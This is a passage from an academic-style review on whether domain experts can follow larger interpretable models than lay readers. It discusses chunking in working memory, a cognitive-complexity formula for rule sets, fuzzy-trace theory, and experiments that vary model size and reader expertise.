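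Knowing the four groups is not enough to compute a total, because the groups don't show how many points each finding is worth. Take a patient of 80 with raised creatinine, low blood pressure, a fast pulse and fast breathing. The points are 2 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 9, just under the threshold. To calculate this, the physician has to check all twelve findings and know the points for those that are present. A patient with exactly one finding in each group could score anything from 4 to 13, so a physician who remembers only the groups can't tell whether that patient is at high risk. The physician has to either remember twelve weights or read twelve lines on the page. Medical expertise reduces neither number, although it may prevent mistakes in judging whether a finding is present.

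A what-if question about one term needs only one weight. If the same patient's urea rises too, anyone can see from the line for urea that the total goes from 9 to 10 and the patient becomes high-risk. Expertise helps more if the question is about a group of terms. A physician knows that if the patient's kidneys fail completely, urea will rise and urine output will probably fall, which would bring the total to 13. The lay reader can do the sum but doesn't know which lines to change. A larger memory would not replace the physician's knowledge of how the findings depend on one another.

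How much expertise helps therefore depends on the task. It helps a lot with describing the score, a little with computing it, and not at all with answering a question about a single term. Step 4 is too general because "understanding" covers all three tasks.

Experiments on chunking also suggest that people need extra time to recall the individual items in a chunk. Huang and Awh (2018), in *Chunking in working memory via content-free labels*, showed students eight colours for 0.4 seconds. A second later, they marked one position and asked which of two colours had been there. When the colours always came in the same pairs, the estimated number of colours students remembered rose from 3.5 to 4.8, but correct answers took almost 0.2 seconds longer. Letters that formed two-letter words gave a similar result. In another experiment, with 2.5 seconds to answer, students remembered 4.1 colours from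 familiar pairs and 2.8 from random ones. With one second, the figures were 2.4 and 2.3, so familiar pairs helped very little.

Huang and Awh conclude that people hold only a label for each pair and have to retrieve its contents before using them. The delay of a fifth of a second is trivial for someone reading a risk score. The greater difficulty is that the students could retrieve the contents because they had already learned the pairs. A physician can recall creatinine, urea and urine output from the label "kidney", but would have to learn this score to recall the numbers 2, 1 and 3, which a clerk could learn too.

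Chunking may help less when only some of a score's terms form groups. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* reports two recognition experiments in which people heard lists containing some familiar pairs. They remembered the pairs better, but not the remaining single words, which should also have benefited if chunking saved room in memory. People may have used their knowledge of a pair to restore a half-forgotten memory of it, without freeing any room. In that case, a physician's knowledge of three kidney tests would not make it easier to remember an unrelated term such as the day of admission, and multiplying the number of chunks by the terms per chunk would overstate how many terms the physician can hold in memory.

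### Sabbatini's formula for a reader's effort

If the benefit of expertise varies this much, a single number of terms is a crude way to express it. *A Parametric Model of Cognitive Complexity for Symbolic Knowledge-Based Decision Systems* (Sabbatini, 2026) proposes a formula that estimates how much effort a set of rules requires from a particular kind of reader. The formula starts with two quantities for each rule.

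The *branching factor* B is the number of alternative ways to satisfy the rule. A single condition has B = 1, and so do several single conditions joined by "and". Two conditions joined by "or" have B = 2. A rule that requires any two of four conditions has B = 6, because there are six such pairs.

The *structural cost* C measures the work of evaluating the conditions. For a single condition, it is the square of the number of variables plus an amount for each constant. A number adds 1, so "petal length above 5.0", which has one variable and one number, has C = 1² + 1 = 2. A numerical range adds 2 because it has two ends, a list of categories adds the number of its members, and a vague value such as "medium" adds the number of levels on its scale. "Not" adds 1. When "and" joins conditions, C is the sum of their C values, and when "or" joins them, C is the average of their C values, weighted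 by the number of ways to satisfy each.

The effort for one rule is

W = C^γC × B^γB

and the effort for the whole set is

E = s^γs × (mean W) × α^γα

where s is the number of rules. The factor α is 1 if the reader can take the rules in any order. In an ordered list, a rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, so the reader has to keep those in mind as well. Sabbatini then sets α to the average position in the list, (s + 1)/2.

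The four exponents γ describe the reader. An exponent of 1 leaves a quantity as it is, a higher one amplifies it, and a lower one dampens it. A "domain user", who is not an expert, has exponents of 1.3 for both properties of a single rule (C and B) and 0.7 for both properties of the whole set (s and α). A "domain expert" has 0.7 for C and B and 1.3 for s and α.

Sabbatini applies the formula to several rule sets that classify iris flowers into three species by the length and width of their petals. One of them, KB3, is an ordered list of five simple rules that comes from a decision tree. Four rules have one condition each, with C = 2 and B = 1. The fifth covers all remaining flowers and costs nothing. The average position is 3. For the domain user, the mean effort per rule is 4 × 2^1.3 / 5 ≈ 1.97, and for the domain expert it is 4 × 2^0.7 / 5 ≈ 1.30. The totals are

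domain user: 5^0.7 × 1.97 × 3^0.7 ≈ 13.11

domain expert: 5^1.3 × 1.30 × 3^1.3 ≈ 43.93

KB5 classifies every flower the same way using three more complicated rules, one per species, which the reader can take in any order. Their C values are 4, 2 and 6, and their B values are 1, 2 and 2. The mean effort per rule is about 12.47 for the domain user and 3.66 for the domain expert.

| Reader | Five simple rules in order (KB3) | Three complex rules in any order (KB5) |
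|---|---|---|
| All exponents 1 | 24.00 | 20.00 |
| Domain user | 13.11 | 26.91 |
| Domain expert | 43.93 | 15.26 |

The domain user does better with the five simple rules, and the domain expert does better with the three complex ones. The figures can be compared only within a row, because changing the exponents also changes the scale. For example, 13.11 and 43.93 don't show that experts find the simple list three times as hard as other people do.

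Sabbatini's expert accepts more complicated rules than the domain user does but wants fewer of them. Doubling the structural complexity of every rule multiplies the expert's effort by 2^0.7, or about 1.6, and the domain user's by about 2.5. Doubling the number of rules in an unordered set multiplies the expert's effort by about 2.5 and the domain user's by about 1.6. The expert's size limit should be higher than the novice's if a designer counts the conditions within a rule as terms, but lower if the designer counts rules.

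These results depend on the exponents, which Sabbatini chose as illustrations and did not measure on readers, leaving that for later work. Different values would give different rankings. Sabbatini justifies using exponents by appealing to the Weber–Fechner law, under which a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. But a power is not a logarithm, so the law supports the formula only loosely.

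The formula also doesn't account for chunks. In a weighted sum of twelve variables, the variables alone contribute 12² = 144, whether they form four familiar groups or are unrelated. The formula's domain expert copes better than its domain user with any complicated rule, even one made of unrelated variables, which is the equivalent of a shuffled chessboard. Sabbatini lists the semantic properties of rules among the things the formula leaves out. The formula is useful for showing that "more terms for experts" can mean several things, but it provides no evidence about which is true.

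### Whether experts want more detail or less

*Fuzzy-trace theory*, a psychological theory of memory and decision-making, gives a reason to doubt the assumption made so far that an expert who can take in more terms will benefit from seeing them. According to the theory, people store information both *verbatim*, as exact words and numbers, and as *gist*, the simple meaning that matters for a decision. A patient who hears that an operation has a 2% risk of death may remember the number and, separately, that the operation could kill. People prefer to decide by the simplest gist that still distinguishes their options, and they rely on gist more as they gain experience in a field.

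In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Broniatowski (2021) applies the theory to machine learning. One example is a model that advises a physician not to prescribe antibiotics for a sore throat. A detailed explanation would list about ten symptoms with their weights and show that they add up to a 5–10% chance of a bacterial infection. The gist would be that antibiotics will almost certainly not help, may cause side effects, and can harm other people by encouraging resistance. Broniatowski recommends that an interpretable system give no more detail than a decision needs, and holds that subject experts prefer the gist.

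Broniatowski also doubts that one measure of interpretability can suit everyone, but thinks there could be a measure for each intended audience. This agrees with the case for setting the size limit by audience, but it may reverse which audience gets the smaller limit, because experts could need fewer terms than novices.

Reyna and Lloyd (2006), in *Physician Decision Making and Cardiac Risk*, asked students and physicians with varying knowledge of heart disease to judge nine hypothetical patients at three levels of risk. The more knowledgeable groups told the levels apart better but used fewer kinds of information. Helm, McCormick and Reyna, in *Expert Decision making*, add that cardiologists mostly either discharged patients or sent them to intensive care, while general physicians also used the levels of care in between. They also report that emergency medical technicians relied on fewer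 kinds of information as they gained experience. When a guideline did not suit a patient, the experienced technicians were more likely to break it and give better care.

These results show how many facts experts use when they decide about a patient, not how many terms they can follow in a model. A cardiologist who relies on three facts has picked them from many and may need a different three for the next patient, a choice that a fixed three-term model would not offer. The results still count against giving physicians a twenty-term score at the bedside merely because they might be able to chunk it.

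Reliance on gist can also lead experts astray. Helm and colleagues describe an experiment in which medical students, residents and physicians chose between surgery and medical treatment, based on either the chance of survival or the chance of death. The wording made no significant difference to the students' choices, but it influenced those of the residents and physicians. Reyna (2018), in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, accepts that certain biases grow with experience, but argues that the same way of thinking usually leads to better decisions. Still, an expert who sees only the gist of a model's output lacks the details needed to correct it if it is misleading.

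Details matter most when the expert's job is to check the model rather than decide with it. Broniatowski similarly distinguishes interpretation, which helps someone make a decision, from explanation, which describes how a model produced its output and helps someone find faults. He cites work on pneumonia in which a model learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without that care their risk would have been much higher, so a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have endangered them.

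A physician who saw only "low risk" for such a patient would have had no reason to suspect the asthma term, and a modelling expert could have seen the term without knowing it was wrong. Finding the fault took both seeing the term and medical knowledge, so when checking a model, domain experts need to see all the terms more than other readers do. Leaving out asthma to shorten the model would not necessarily have removed the fault, because related variables, such as asthma drugs, could carry part of the same effect.

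This reply defends long models for experts without relying on chunks. A physician with time and a printed page can examine twenty terms one by one and recognise a wrong sign on any of them. Memory becomes a limit when a fault involves several terms, for example when two weights each look reasonable but together count the same illness twice. A physician who sees the two terms as one group can find such a fault more easily than someone who sees two separate lines.

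## Experiments that vary the size of a model

Step 4 of the argument is that readers understand a model better when they can hold more of it in mind. If so, similar readers should understand larger models less well. Several research groups have tested this by giving similar people models of different sizes.

### Two terms or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 laypeople in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. Some had a model with two terms, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one with eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each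 apartment, and both models predicted the same price for typical apartments, so only the presentation differed.

In the first experiment, people looked at an apartment and did a simulation task, guessing what price the model would predict. They then saw the model's prediction and estimated the price themselves. The average apartment cost about $1.2 million.

| Model | Average error in guessing the model's prediction | Average gap between own estimate and the model's |
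|---|---|---|
| Two terms, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 |
| Eight terms, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 |
| Two terms, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 |
| Eight terms, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 |

When people could see the model's weights, their error in simulating it was about twice as large with eight terms as with two. People who saw eight weights did worse than people who saw none. In a second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, the errors with visible weights were $12,000 for two terms and $26,000 for eight. Lage and colleagues, who tested laypeople on rule sets, also found that size affects simulation.

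This doesn't show that memory caused the errors. The weights stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember them. But people with the longer model had to do eight multiplications instead of two, and one of the eight weights was puzzling because it lowered the price for each additional room. (It corrected for bedrooms and bathrooms, which the model counted separately.) Some of the extra error may come from arithmetic or from confusion about that weight.

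Model size had much less influence on people's own estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected people to follow a visible two-term model more closely than a hidden eight-term one, but found no significant difference. Among people who had a model, those who saw eight weights followed it least and made the largest errors in pricing typical apartments. Their average error was $248,000, compared with $232,000 in the best group and $331,000 among people who had no model. Showing eight weights made the model much harder to simulate, but people's average error was higher than the best group's by only about 1% of the average price.

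The experiments also tested whether people notice a model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights could have spotted the reason, yet in the first two experiments their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who couldn't see the weights. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw any model, and this difference disappeared.

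A fourth experiment used only the two-term model and left out the guessing step, in case people were holding on to their own guess of the model's prediction. Half the participants saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. Without the warning, people valued it at $1.43 million on average if they could see the weights and $1.32 million if they couldn't. With the warning, both groups valued it at $1.27 million.

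Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the visible weights drew people's attention away from the odd apartment. They call this visual information overload and distinguish it from load on working memory. The number of terms had no strong effect on whether people corrected the mistake, and the problem appeared even with two terms, which anyone can hold in memory. A lower limit on terms would therefore not have solved the problem, but a short warning did. The result also complicates the case for showing every term to someone checking a model, because most people know that three bathrooms are too many for a small apartment but can only use that knowledge if they look at the apartment's details.

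### The path through a tree

A reader can often ignore most of a decision tree. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) measured how much the ignored part matters. Their trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals, birds and insects. Of the 69 participants, 52 completed all 98 survey questions. The participants classified animals, worked out which features would have to change to put an animal in another class, checked statements against the tree, and looked for unusual members of a class, such as flightless birds.

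The depth of the deepest leaf a person needed to answer mattered most. When people classified animals, greater depth significantly increased answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons and perceived difficulty in 16 of 18. Extra leaves elsewhere in the tree also slowed people down, but only on nontrivial questions. They mattered most when people searched for unusual animals and had to scan the whole tree. Size had little effect on accuracy. In the classification task, people answered correctly about 98% of the time, which left little room for a difference.

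People's ratings of a tree's difficulty followed its total size more closely than their performance did. Across 11 trees, the correlation between the number of leaves and the average difficulty rating was 0.97. A designer who asks people which tree looks simpler may therefore cut leaves that hardly affect how well those people do their task.

Piltaver and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 means that one tree is much easier to understand. On average, participants rated a tree with 4 leaves 1.92 points easier than one with 10, and a tree with meaningful feature and class names 1.54 points easier than the same tree with meaningless names. By this measure, meaningful names helped nearly as much as removing six leaves. Each figure reflects only opinions about a single pair of trees, but the second is consistent with the idea that prior knowledge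 makes a model easier to understand.

The survey included 19 data-mining experts and 26 students who finished every task. The experts classified animals correctly 99% of the time, and the students made about three times as many mistakes. The experts' lead was larger in working out which features to change (96% against 83%) and in looking for unusual animals (89% against 64%). The two groups did equally well at checking statements.

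These were modelling experts, and the trees needed only school biology, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of domain expertise. It also doesn't show that modelling experts can cope with larger trees, because Piltaver and colleagues compared the two groups on each task, not at each tree size. The experts may have outperformed the other group by the same margin on small and large trees, in which case they wouldn't need a higher size limit.

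In an earlier experiment, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, trees and rules. Business students who had never used any of these formats classified cases, checked statements, and judged whether two models were equivalent. Piltaver and colleagues report that the students did best with tables in which each case matches exactly one entry. With larger models they made more mistakes, took longer and felt less confident, though the pattern was weaker in some parts of the study. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, point out that Huysmans and colleagues did not report what the students knew about the subject of the data. Lack of knowledge could therefore partly explain why the larger models were hard.

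### When a longer model is more convincing

Following a model correctly is different from finding it believable. "An animal with a trunk is an elephant" is a short rule that works well, but a description that adds tusks, large ears and thick grey skin gives a better idea of the animal. Fürnkranz and colleagues suspected that people might find longer rules more plausible for this reason. They showed 390 online participants pairs of rules, one short and one long, about poisonous mushrooms, traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, and films.

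People had no strong preference for the shorter rules, and in two of the four topics they slightly preferred the longer ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues had chosen topics that people would understand but couldn't judge reliably, so the participants' answers reflect common sense rather than expertise. The researchers also mention medical experts who found rules more plausible when supporting findings were added.

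This result is compatible with the larger simulation errors for eight-term models, because a reader may find a long rule convincing and still apply it incorrectly. A strict limit on the number of terms may not make people more likely to accept a model's advice, and it may remove details that readers expect to see.

Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) might have shown whether familiarity with the subject affects such judgments. They asked students to compare pairs of models for two data sets, one on employment, which the students probably knew something about, and one on contact lenses, which they probably didn't. Fürnkranz and colleagues say the study had 100 students and list it as evidence that larger models can be more interpretable, but Piltaver and colleagues say it had 50 students and found more complex models less understandable. Because these accounts conflict, it would be unwise to cite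 the study for either conclusion or for an effect of familiarity.

### Measuring effort instead of counting terms

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, proposed counting what the reader sees instead of the model's terms. They worked with additive models, which plot one curve for each variable. A *visual chunk* is a stretch of a curve between two turning points, so a curve that rises, falls and rises again has three. Some variables have a straight line instead of a curve, or a single bar that shows the weight. The load of the whole display is proportional to

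curve sections + α × straight-line graphs + β × bars

where α and β express how much work a straight line or a bar takes compared with one section of a curve. A visual chunk is not a chunk in Cowan's sense, because it depends only on the drawing and is the same for every reader.

To estimate α and β, Abdul and colleagues timed 305 people as they studied and memorised displays with 4, 8 or 12 variables. They fitted an equation for the logarithm of the reading time, in which a straight-line graph added about 1.8 times as much as a curve section, and a bar added about two thirds as much as a straight-line graph.

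The data give more support for counting graphs than for counting sections of curves. In the original equation, reading time rose with the number of curves but, for a given number of curves, fell slightly as the number of sections increased. Abdul and colleagues merged the two effects into one positive figure because the number of sections in their displays rose almost in step with the number of curves. The equation also explained only about a third of the variation in reading time.

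The COGAM method uses this measure to simplify an additive model. It smooths some curves, turns others into bars, and drops the least useful variables. Abdul and colleagues tested it on a model of house prices. The 398 participants had all passed a chart-reading test, and each saw only bars, only curves, or COGAM's mixture of the two.

People read the mixture about as fast as the bars, and both faster than the full set of curves. They also reproduced the bars and the mixture more accurately from memory. But when they answered what-if questions with the display in front of them again, their errors were smallest with the full curves, larger with the mixture, and largest with the bars. People can read the price change between two values off a curve, but they have to multiply to get it from a bar. This counts against step 4 as a general claim, because what people could hold in mind did not predict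 how well they could use the model with the display in view.

In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) simulate the reader. They first asked 24 students to think aloud while working with decision trees and lists of weights. With weights, some students did rough arithmetic, and others only remembered which variables pushed the result in which direction. With trees, the students followed the branches from the top.

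Rawshan and colleagues built these strategies into a program called CoXAM. It stores each weight as a separate record in memory, and each question in a tree as several records. A record that the simulated reader has used often or recently is easier to retrieve, and one that is too weak is lost. The program learns to choose the strategy with the highest value of

chance of a correct answer − γ × time needed

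where γ is the price that a particular reader puts on time.

Rawshan and colleagues then asked 340 people online to predict how an AI system would classify wines or mushrooms and to try to reverse its decision by changing one property. The explanations showed either three or six weights, or a tree two or three levels deep. This difference in size had no significant effect, and they left it out of the rest of their analysis.

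The form of the explanation mattered more. People predicted the mushroom classification correctly 78.7% of the time when they could see the tree and 63.9% of the time when they had to rely on memory. For wine, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. People who had learned weights did about as well from memory as when they could see them. CoXAM reproduced the average accuracy across conditions closely for predictions (correlation 0.91) and less closely for changes (0.72).

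The interviews suggest why six weights were no harder than three. Students often skipped the variables that contributed little, and one mainly looked at two measurements of the mushroom and the model's constant. A reader who uses only two or three terms has in effect shortened the model. Rawshan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would also explain why people can cope with a list that exceeds their memory limit.

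Neither method lets the reader's knowledge of the field vary. COGAM's formula gives a display the same load for everyone. CoXAM adjusts to each person, but only through four settings: how easily the person forgets, how noisy their decisions are, how much they value time, and how far they overshoot when they change a property to reverse a decision. CoXAM stores every weight separately, so a simulated physician couldn't remember three kidney tests as one unit. If CoXAM allowed such groups, it could turn step 3 into numerical predictions, which researchers could compare with real physicians' answers.

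### Whether there is a limit at seven

None of these experiments shows that understanding breaks down at seven terms, or at any fixed number, though most couldn't have shown it. An experiment with two sizes, such as two and eight terms, can't distinguish a gradual decline from a sudden one. Abdul and colleagues used three sizes, but their equation assumes a steady increase. The best evidence is a survey by Piltaver and colleagues, which included trees with fewer than seven leaves and trees with more. They report that answers became slower as leaves were added, rather than a jump at one size. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Huysmans and colleagues did conclude that a model stops being useful in practice beyond some level of complexity. That level could depend on the format and the task, and it needn't match the limit of working memory.

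For lay readers, the results support limiting the number of terms for some tasks. Two terms are much better than eight when people have to predict a linear model's output without a calculator, but the difference is small when they only have to use the model's advice. When they have to answer what-if questions, a richer display can be better than a simpler one. A single size limit therefore can't suit all these tasks, even for one kind of reader.

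We can learn little about domain experts from these results, because the participants were laypeople, students or people who work with computers. The researchers also chose topics that need no special knowledge, such as apartments and animals. In their interviews, Rawshan and colleagues replaced labels such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2" to reduce the influence of prior knowledge. This is sensible when comparing formats, but it removes some of the knowledge that an expert would use to group the terms.

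A test of the audience-relative budget would need to give both novices and domain experts short and long versions of the same model. If the budget does depend on the audience, lengthening the model should reduce the experts' performance less than the novices'. Better overall performance by the experts would not be enough, since they might do better at every size.

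## Studies that compare readers with different expertise

If extra terms hurt experts less than novices, that would support setting different size limits for different audiences. Statisticians call this pattern an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor (the model's length) depends on another (who is reading). The invented figures below show how it would appear in a simulation task.

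| Readers | Correct with 6 terms | Correct with 20 terms | Loss from the extra terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
| Experts, if they cope better with length | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Experts, if they are only better at the task | 90% | 65% | 25 points |

Experts would outperform novices whether they are only better at the task in general or also cope better with length, so a study that uses a single model length can't distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a designer wants readers to get at least 75% right, and accuracy falls steadily as terms are added. A model for novices could then have about 12 terms. A model for experts could have about 14 if they are only better at the task, or about 27 if they cope better with length. A small general advantage would therefore justify a slightly longer model for experts, but not the much longer one expected under the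 chunking argument.

### The missing experiment

A limited search found no experiment that gave domain experts and lay people short and long versions of the same model. The closest is a study by Allahyari and Lavesson, which used one group of readers and two topics. As Fürnkranz and colleagues describe it, students found larger models easier to understand than smaller ones when the topic was employment, but harder when it was contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson thought the students knew too little about contact lenses to make sense of a complex model. They suggested that additional attributes and steps may even make a decision easier to follow when the topic is familiar.

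Setting different size limits for different audiences makes sense only if the effect of length depends on how well readers know the subject. This result is a strong form of that interaction, since the extra length seemed to help in the familiar subject. But Piltaver and colleagues' account of the study conflicts with the one given here, and Allahyari and Lavesson asked the students only which of two models was more understandable, without testing whether they could use either.

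A proper test does not need to be very large. Suppose scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, and experts lose 15 points fewer than novices, as in the table. If each person reads either a short model or a long one, an experiment needs about 40 people in each of four groups, or 160 people including 80 experts, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person reads both models, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, a little over 20 experts and as many novices are enough. Detecting a difference of only five points would require nine times as many people.

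Researchers could also compare readers outside medicine. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) notes that hobbyists and professional ornithologists take part in the same biodiversity projects through apps such as Merlin, which identifies birds. A study could recruit people at every level from beginner to professional and test whether tolerance for longer models rises gradually with knowledge.

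### Physicians who rejected short rules

In a 1993 study by Kononenko, which Fürnkranz and colleagues summarise, medical experts rejected the rules from a decision-tree algorithm as too short. They preferred the longer explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, which listed a weight for every attribute and separated the attributes that supported a conclusion from those that counted against it.

A naive Bayes classifier treats each finding as a separate piece of evidence. For a diagnosis, it calculates

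log odds of the disease = log odds before any findings + sum of the findings' weights

The weight of a finding is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among patients with the disease to its frequency among patients without it. For example, a finding that occurs in 60% of patients with the disease and 20% of the others triples the odds of disease, while one that occurs in 10% and 40% divides the odds by four. Every finding gets a weight, so the explanation covers the whole case. A decision tree uses only the few findings needed to separate the patients well enough, so it leaves out much of what a physician would normally consider.

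Length may not be the only reason for the physicians' preference. One explanation was a list of weights, divided into evidence for and against, and the other was a series of conditions. Attributes grouped this way may be easier to take in than the same attributes in random order. Fürnkranz and colleagues also mention no comparison group of lay people, so the preference can't be attributed to medical knowledge. Their own online participants, who weren't experts, also preferred longer rules in two of four subjects.

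A longer explanation can also be too convincing if the findings it lists overlap. Naive Bayes assumes that findings are independent of one another among patients who have the disease, and also among those who don't. Raised creatinine and raised urea break this assumption because both reflect poor kidney function. The classifier still counts them as independent evidence, and a physician who sees both listed as supporting findings may become more confident than the evidence warrants.

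Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish liking a model from understanding it. By their definitions, one model is more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes applying it to new cases. It is more *justifiable* if it conflicts less with what the reader already knows, and more *plausible* if the reader is more likely to accept it. Kononenko's physicians judged plausibility, and perhaps justifiability, since the short rules conflicted with their experience. A size limit based on working memory is meant to protect comprehensibility, which the physicians' preferences don't measure.

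Readers' knowledge can affect how plausible they find a model, regardless of its length. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite work by Pazzani and colleagues in which experts were more willing to accept rules that respected *monotonicity*, meaning that each condition shifted the prediction in the direction the experts expected. A model of any size could meet this preference.

Fürnkranz and colleagues also tested whether their participants preferred longer rules because they misread the "and" between conditions. In everyday English, "I invited friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other. Someone who reads a rule this way will think that each added condition makes it cover more cases rather than fewer. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with additional test questions, which people could answer only if they saw that two conditions in a rule excluded each other.

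For rules about the quality of life in cities, the preference for longer rules disappeared, as the rank correlation between length and preference fell from 0.20 to −0.03. For mushrooms it fell only from 0.37 to 0.28. The new questions also excluded more people (44% failed the entry quiz for mushrooms, up from 13%), so the remaining participants may have been more careful readers in general. Still, the result for cities suggests people sometimes like a longer rule because they have misunderstood it. Physicians could make the same mistake, since medical training doesn't teach the logical meaning of "and".

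### Familiar subjects and subject experts

*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared a familiar subject with an unfamiliar one on a larger scale. In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. Crime was the familiar subject, because most people have some idea of what leads to it, while few know which trees grow where.

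Each person judged 32 cases. They made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and then made a final one. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also got one of four kinds of explanation:

- how much each variable matters to the model in general
- how much each variable contributed to this prediction
- similar cases from the data
- changes to the case that would have reversed the prediction

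Wang and Yin tested whether the explanations helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. The effects differed greatly between the two subject areas. When people knew little about the subject, many of the explanations helped with none of these.

This result supports the idea that knowledge of a field affects what readers get out of an explanation. It is weaker evidence about expertise, because Wang and Yin relied on how much people believed they knew about a subject, and people who follow crime in the news may believe they know a lot about it without being experts. Reoffending and forests also differ in ways other than familiarity, such as how strongly people feel about them. Since Wang and Yin varied the kind of explanation and not its length, their results can't show whether people could handle more variables in the familiar subject.

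*The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) tested four prototype systems that build machine-learning models without requiring users to program. The final analysis covered 38 users, 24 of whom were experts in fields such as botany, conflict studies and counter-terrorism. They filled in a long questionnaire about one of the systems, including whether its results made sense to them, and took tests of their numerical skill and their tendency to think twice before answering.

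People who did well on the tests of numeracy and reflection found the results easier to interpret. Subject expertise did not help predict any of the study's four ratings, which covered interpretability, understanding how the system produced its results, discovering new things and using the graphs. Two of the four systems also had significant effects on interpretability.

For a risk score, these results would suggest adapting the model to readers' skill with numbers instead of their profession. However, the sample was small, and the analysis tried many possible predictors and kept the most useful ones, which can easily miss a real effect or pick up a chance one. The groups also faced unequal tasks, because the subject experts worked with data from their own fields, while data scientists without subject expertise all worked with botany data, one of the harder data sets for making discoveries.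 Participants rated their own understanding, and the study did not vary the size of the models.

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that interpretability did not significantly increase lay people's trust, although they reported understanding the explanations well. It cites other research in which data scientists trusted interpretability tools too much, and in which interpretability did not stop clinicians from following bad advice. These studies used different models, tasks and measures, so comparing them cannot show whether a difference between experts and lay people comes from expertise or from the material.

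### Data scientists at two levels of skill

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, gave the same material to 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists. The task was to explore a model that predicts which passengers survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, with the help of SHAP, a widely used method that divides each prediction into contributions from the input variables:

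model's output = average output + contribution of age + contribution of sex + …

Positive contributions raise the output from the average, and negative ones lower it. SHAP doesn't make the model smaller. It can show the contributions as simple bars or in denser plots that cover many passengers and values.

Participants talked aloud while working through a notebook with a tutorial and many plots. They then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the model and its explanations, and could look back at the plots while answering. The novices answered 80.9% correctly and the experts 74.2%. The groups were almost equally confident, at 5.95 and 6.1 on a seven-point scale.

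Naqvi and colleagues attribute the novices' lead to how the two groups worked. The novices studied every plot closely, memorised details and went back to check before answering. The experts typically examined one plot of each kind, skimmed the others and relied on their first impressions. They resemble the physicians who remembered a patient's overall condition but not the details. This approach may save effort in normal work, but it is a disadvantage in a test about details.

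The novices' lead may be due to chance. It amounts to two thirds of one question, and scores varied widely within both groups. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, runs from an eight-point lead for the experts to a 21-point lead for the novices. The time records only partly fit the explanation that the experts skimmed. The experts spent a smaller share of their session on the tutorial (8.7% against 12.1%), but both groups spent about a third of it on the plots.

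The interviews show more clearly how the two groups differed. Experts formed hypotheses about the data and used SHAP to check them, and many preferred to write their own code. Novices tended to treat the plots as the truth about the data. One novice remembered a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive the *Titanic*, when in fact women were, and took a later case as confirmation. Several experts blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model. Only two experts clearly separated these sources of error.

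The groups also preferred different displays. Experts liked dense plots and tables because they could compare cases and draw their own conclusions, and they found the simple bar charts "too simplistic". Novices preferred the bar charts and described the denser plots as cluttered or confusing. Naqvi and colleagues did not report separate test scores for dense and simple displays, so the experts may not have understood the dense plots any better than the bar charts. The experts also complained that the dense plots were unnecessarily complex. Novices who misread the dense plots early in the session read them more accurately by the end.

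Even a clear difference in performance would not have tested the chunking argument, because the experts specialised in modelling and knew roughly as much about the *Titanic* as everyone else. Naqvi and colleagues use chess research to interpret their results and write that experts handled the task in chunks, but they did not measure chunks.

All 23 participants in the study by Naqvi and colleagues were data scientists, and 21 had a master's degree or a doctorate, so even the "novices" were not lay readers. The researchers divided them mainly by an objective test of AI knowledge. They set the threshold for experts at 67%, partly because this produced groups of similar size. On average, experts rated their own knowledge of machine learning at 5.4 out of 7 and novices rated theirs at 4.5, which is not a large gap.

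Naqvi and colleagues had trouble sorting people by expertise. In their first round of recruitment, they used a questionnaire in which people rated their own AI literacy, alongside the objective test. Almost everyone rated themselves highly, so the questionnaire could not separate experts from novices. The objective test failed too. Of 400 people with high scores, most turned out in interviews to know much less than their scores implied, and they were using generative AI during the study. Naqvi and colleagues discarded that sample and recruited again through more trusted channels. Anyone who wants to give readers different versions of a model faces the same problem, because many people may answer wrongly when a website asks whether they are experts.

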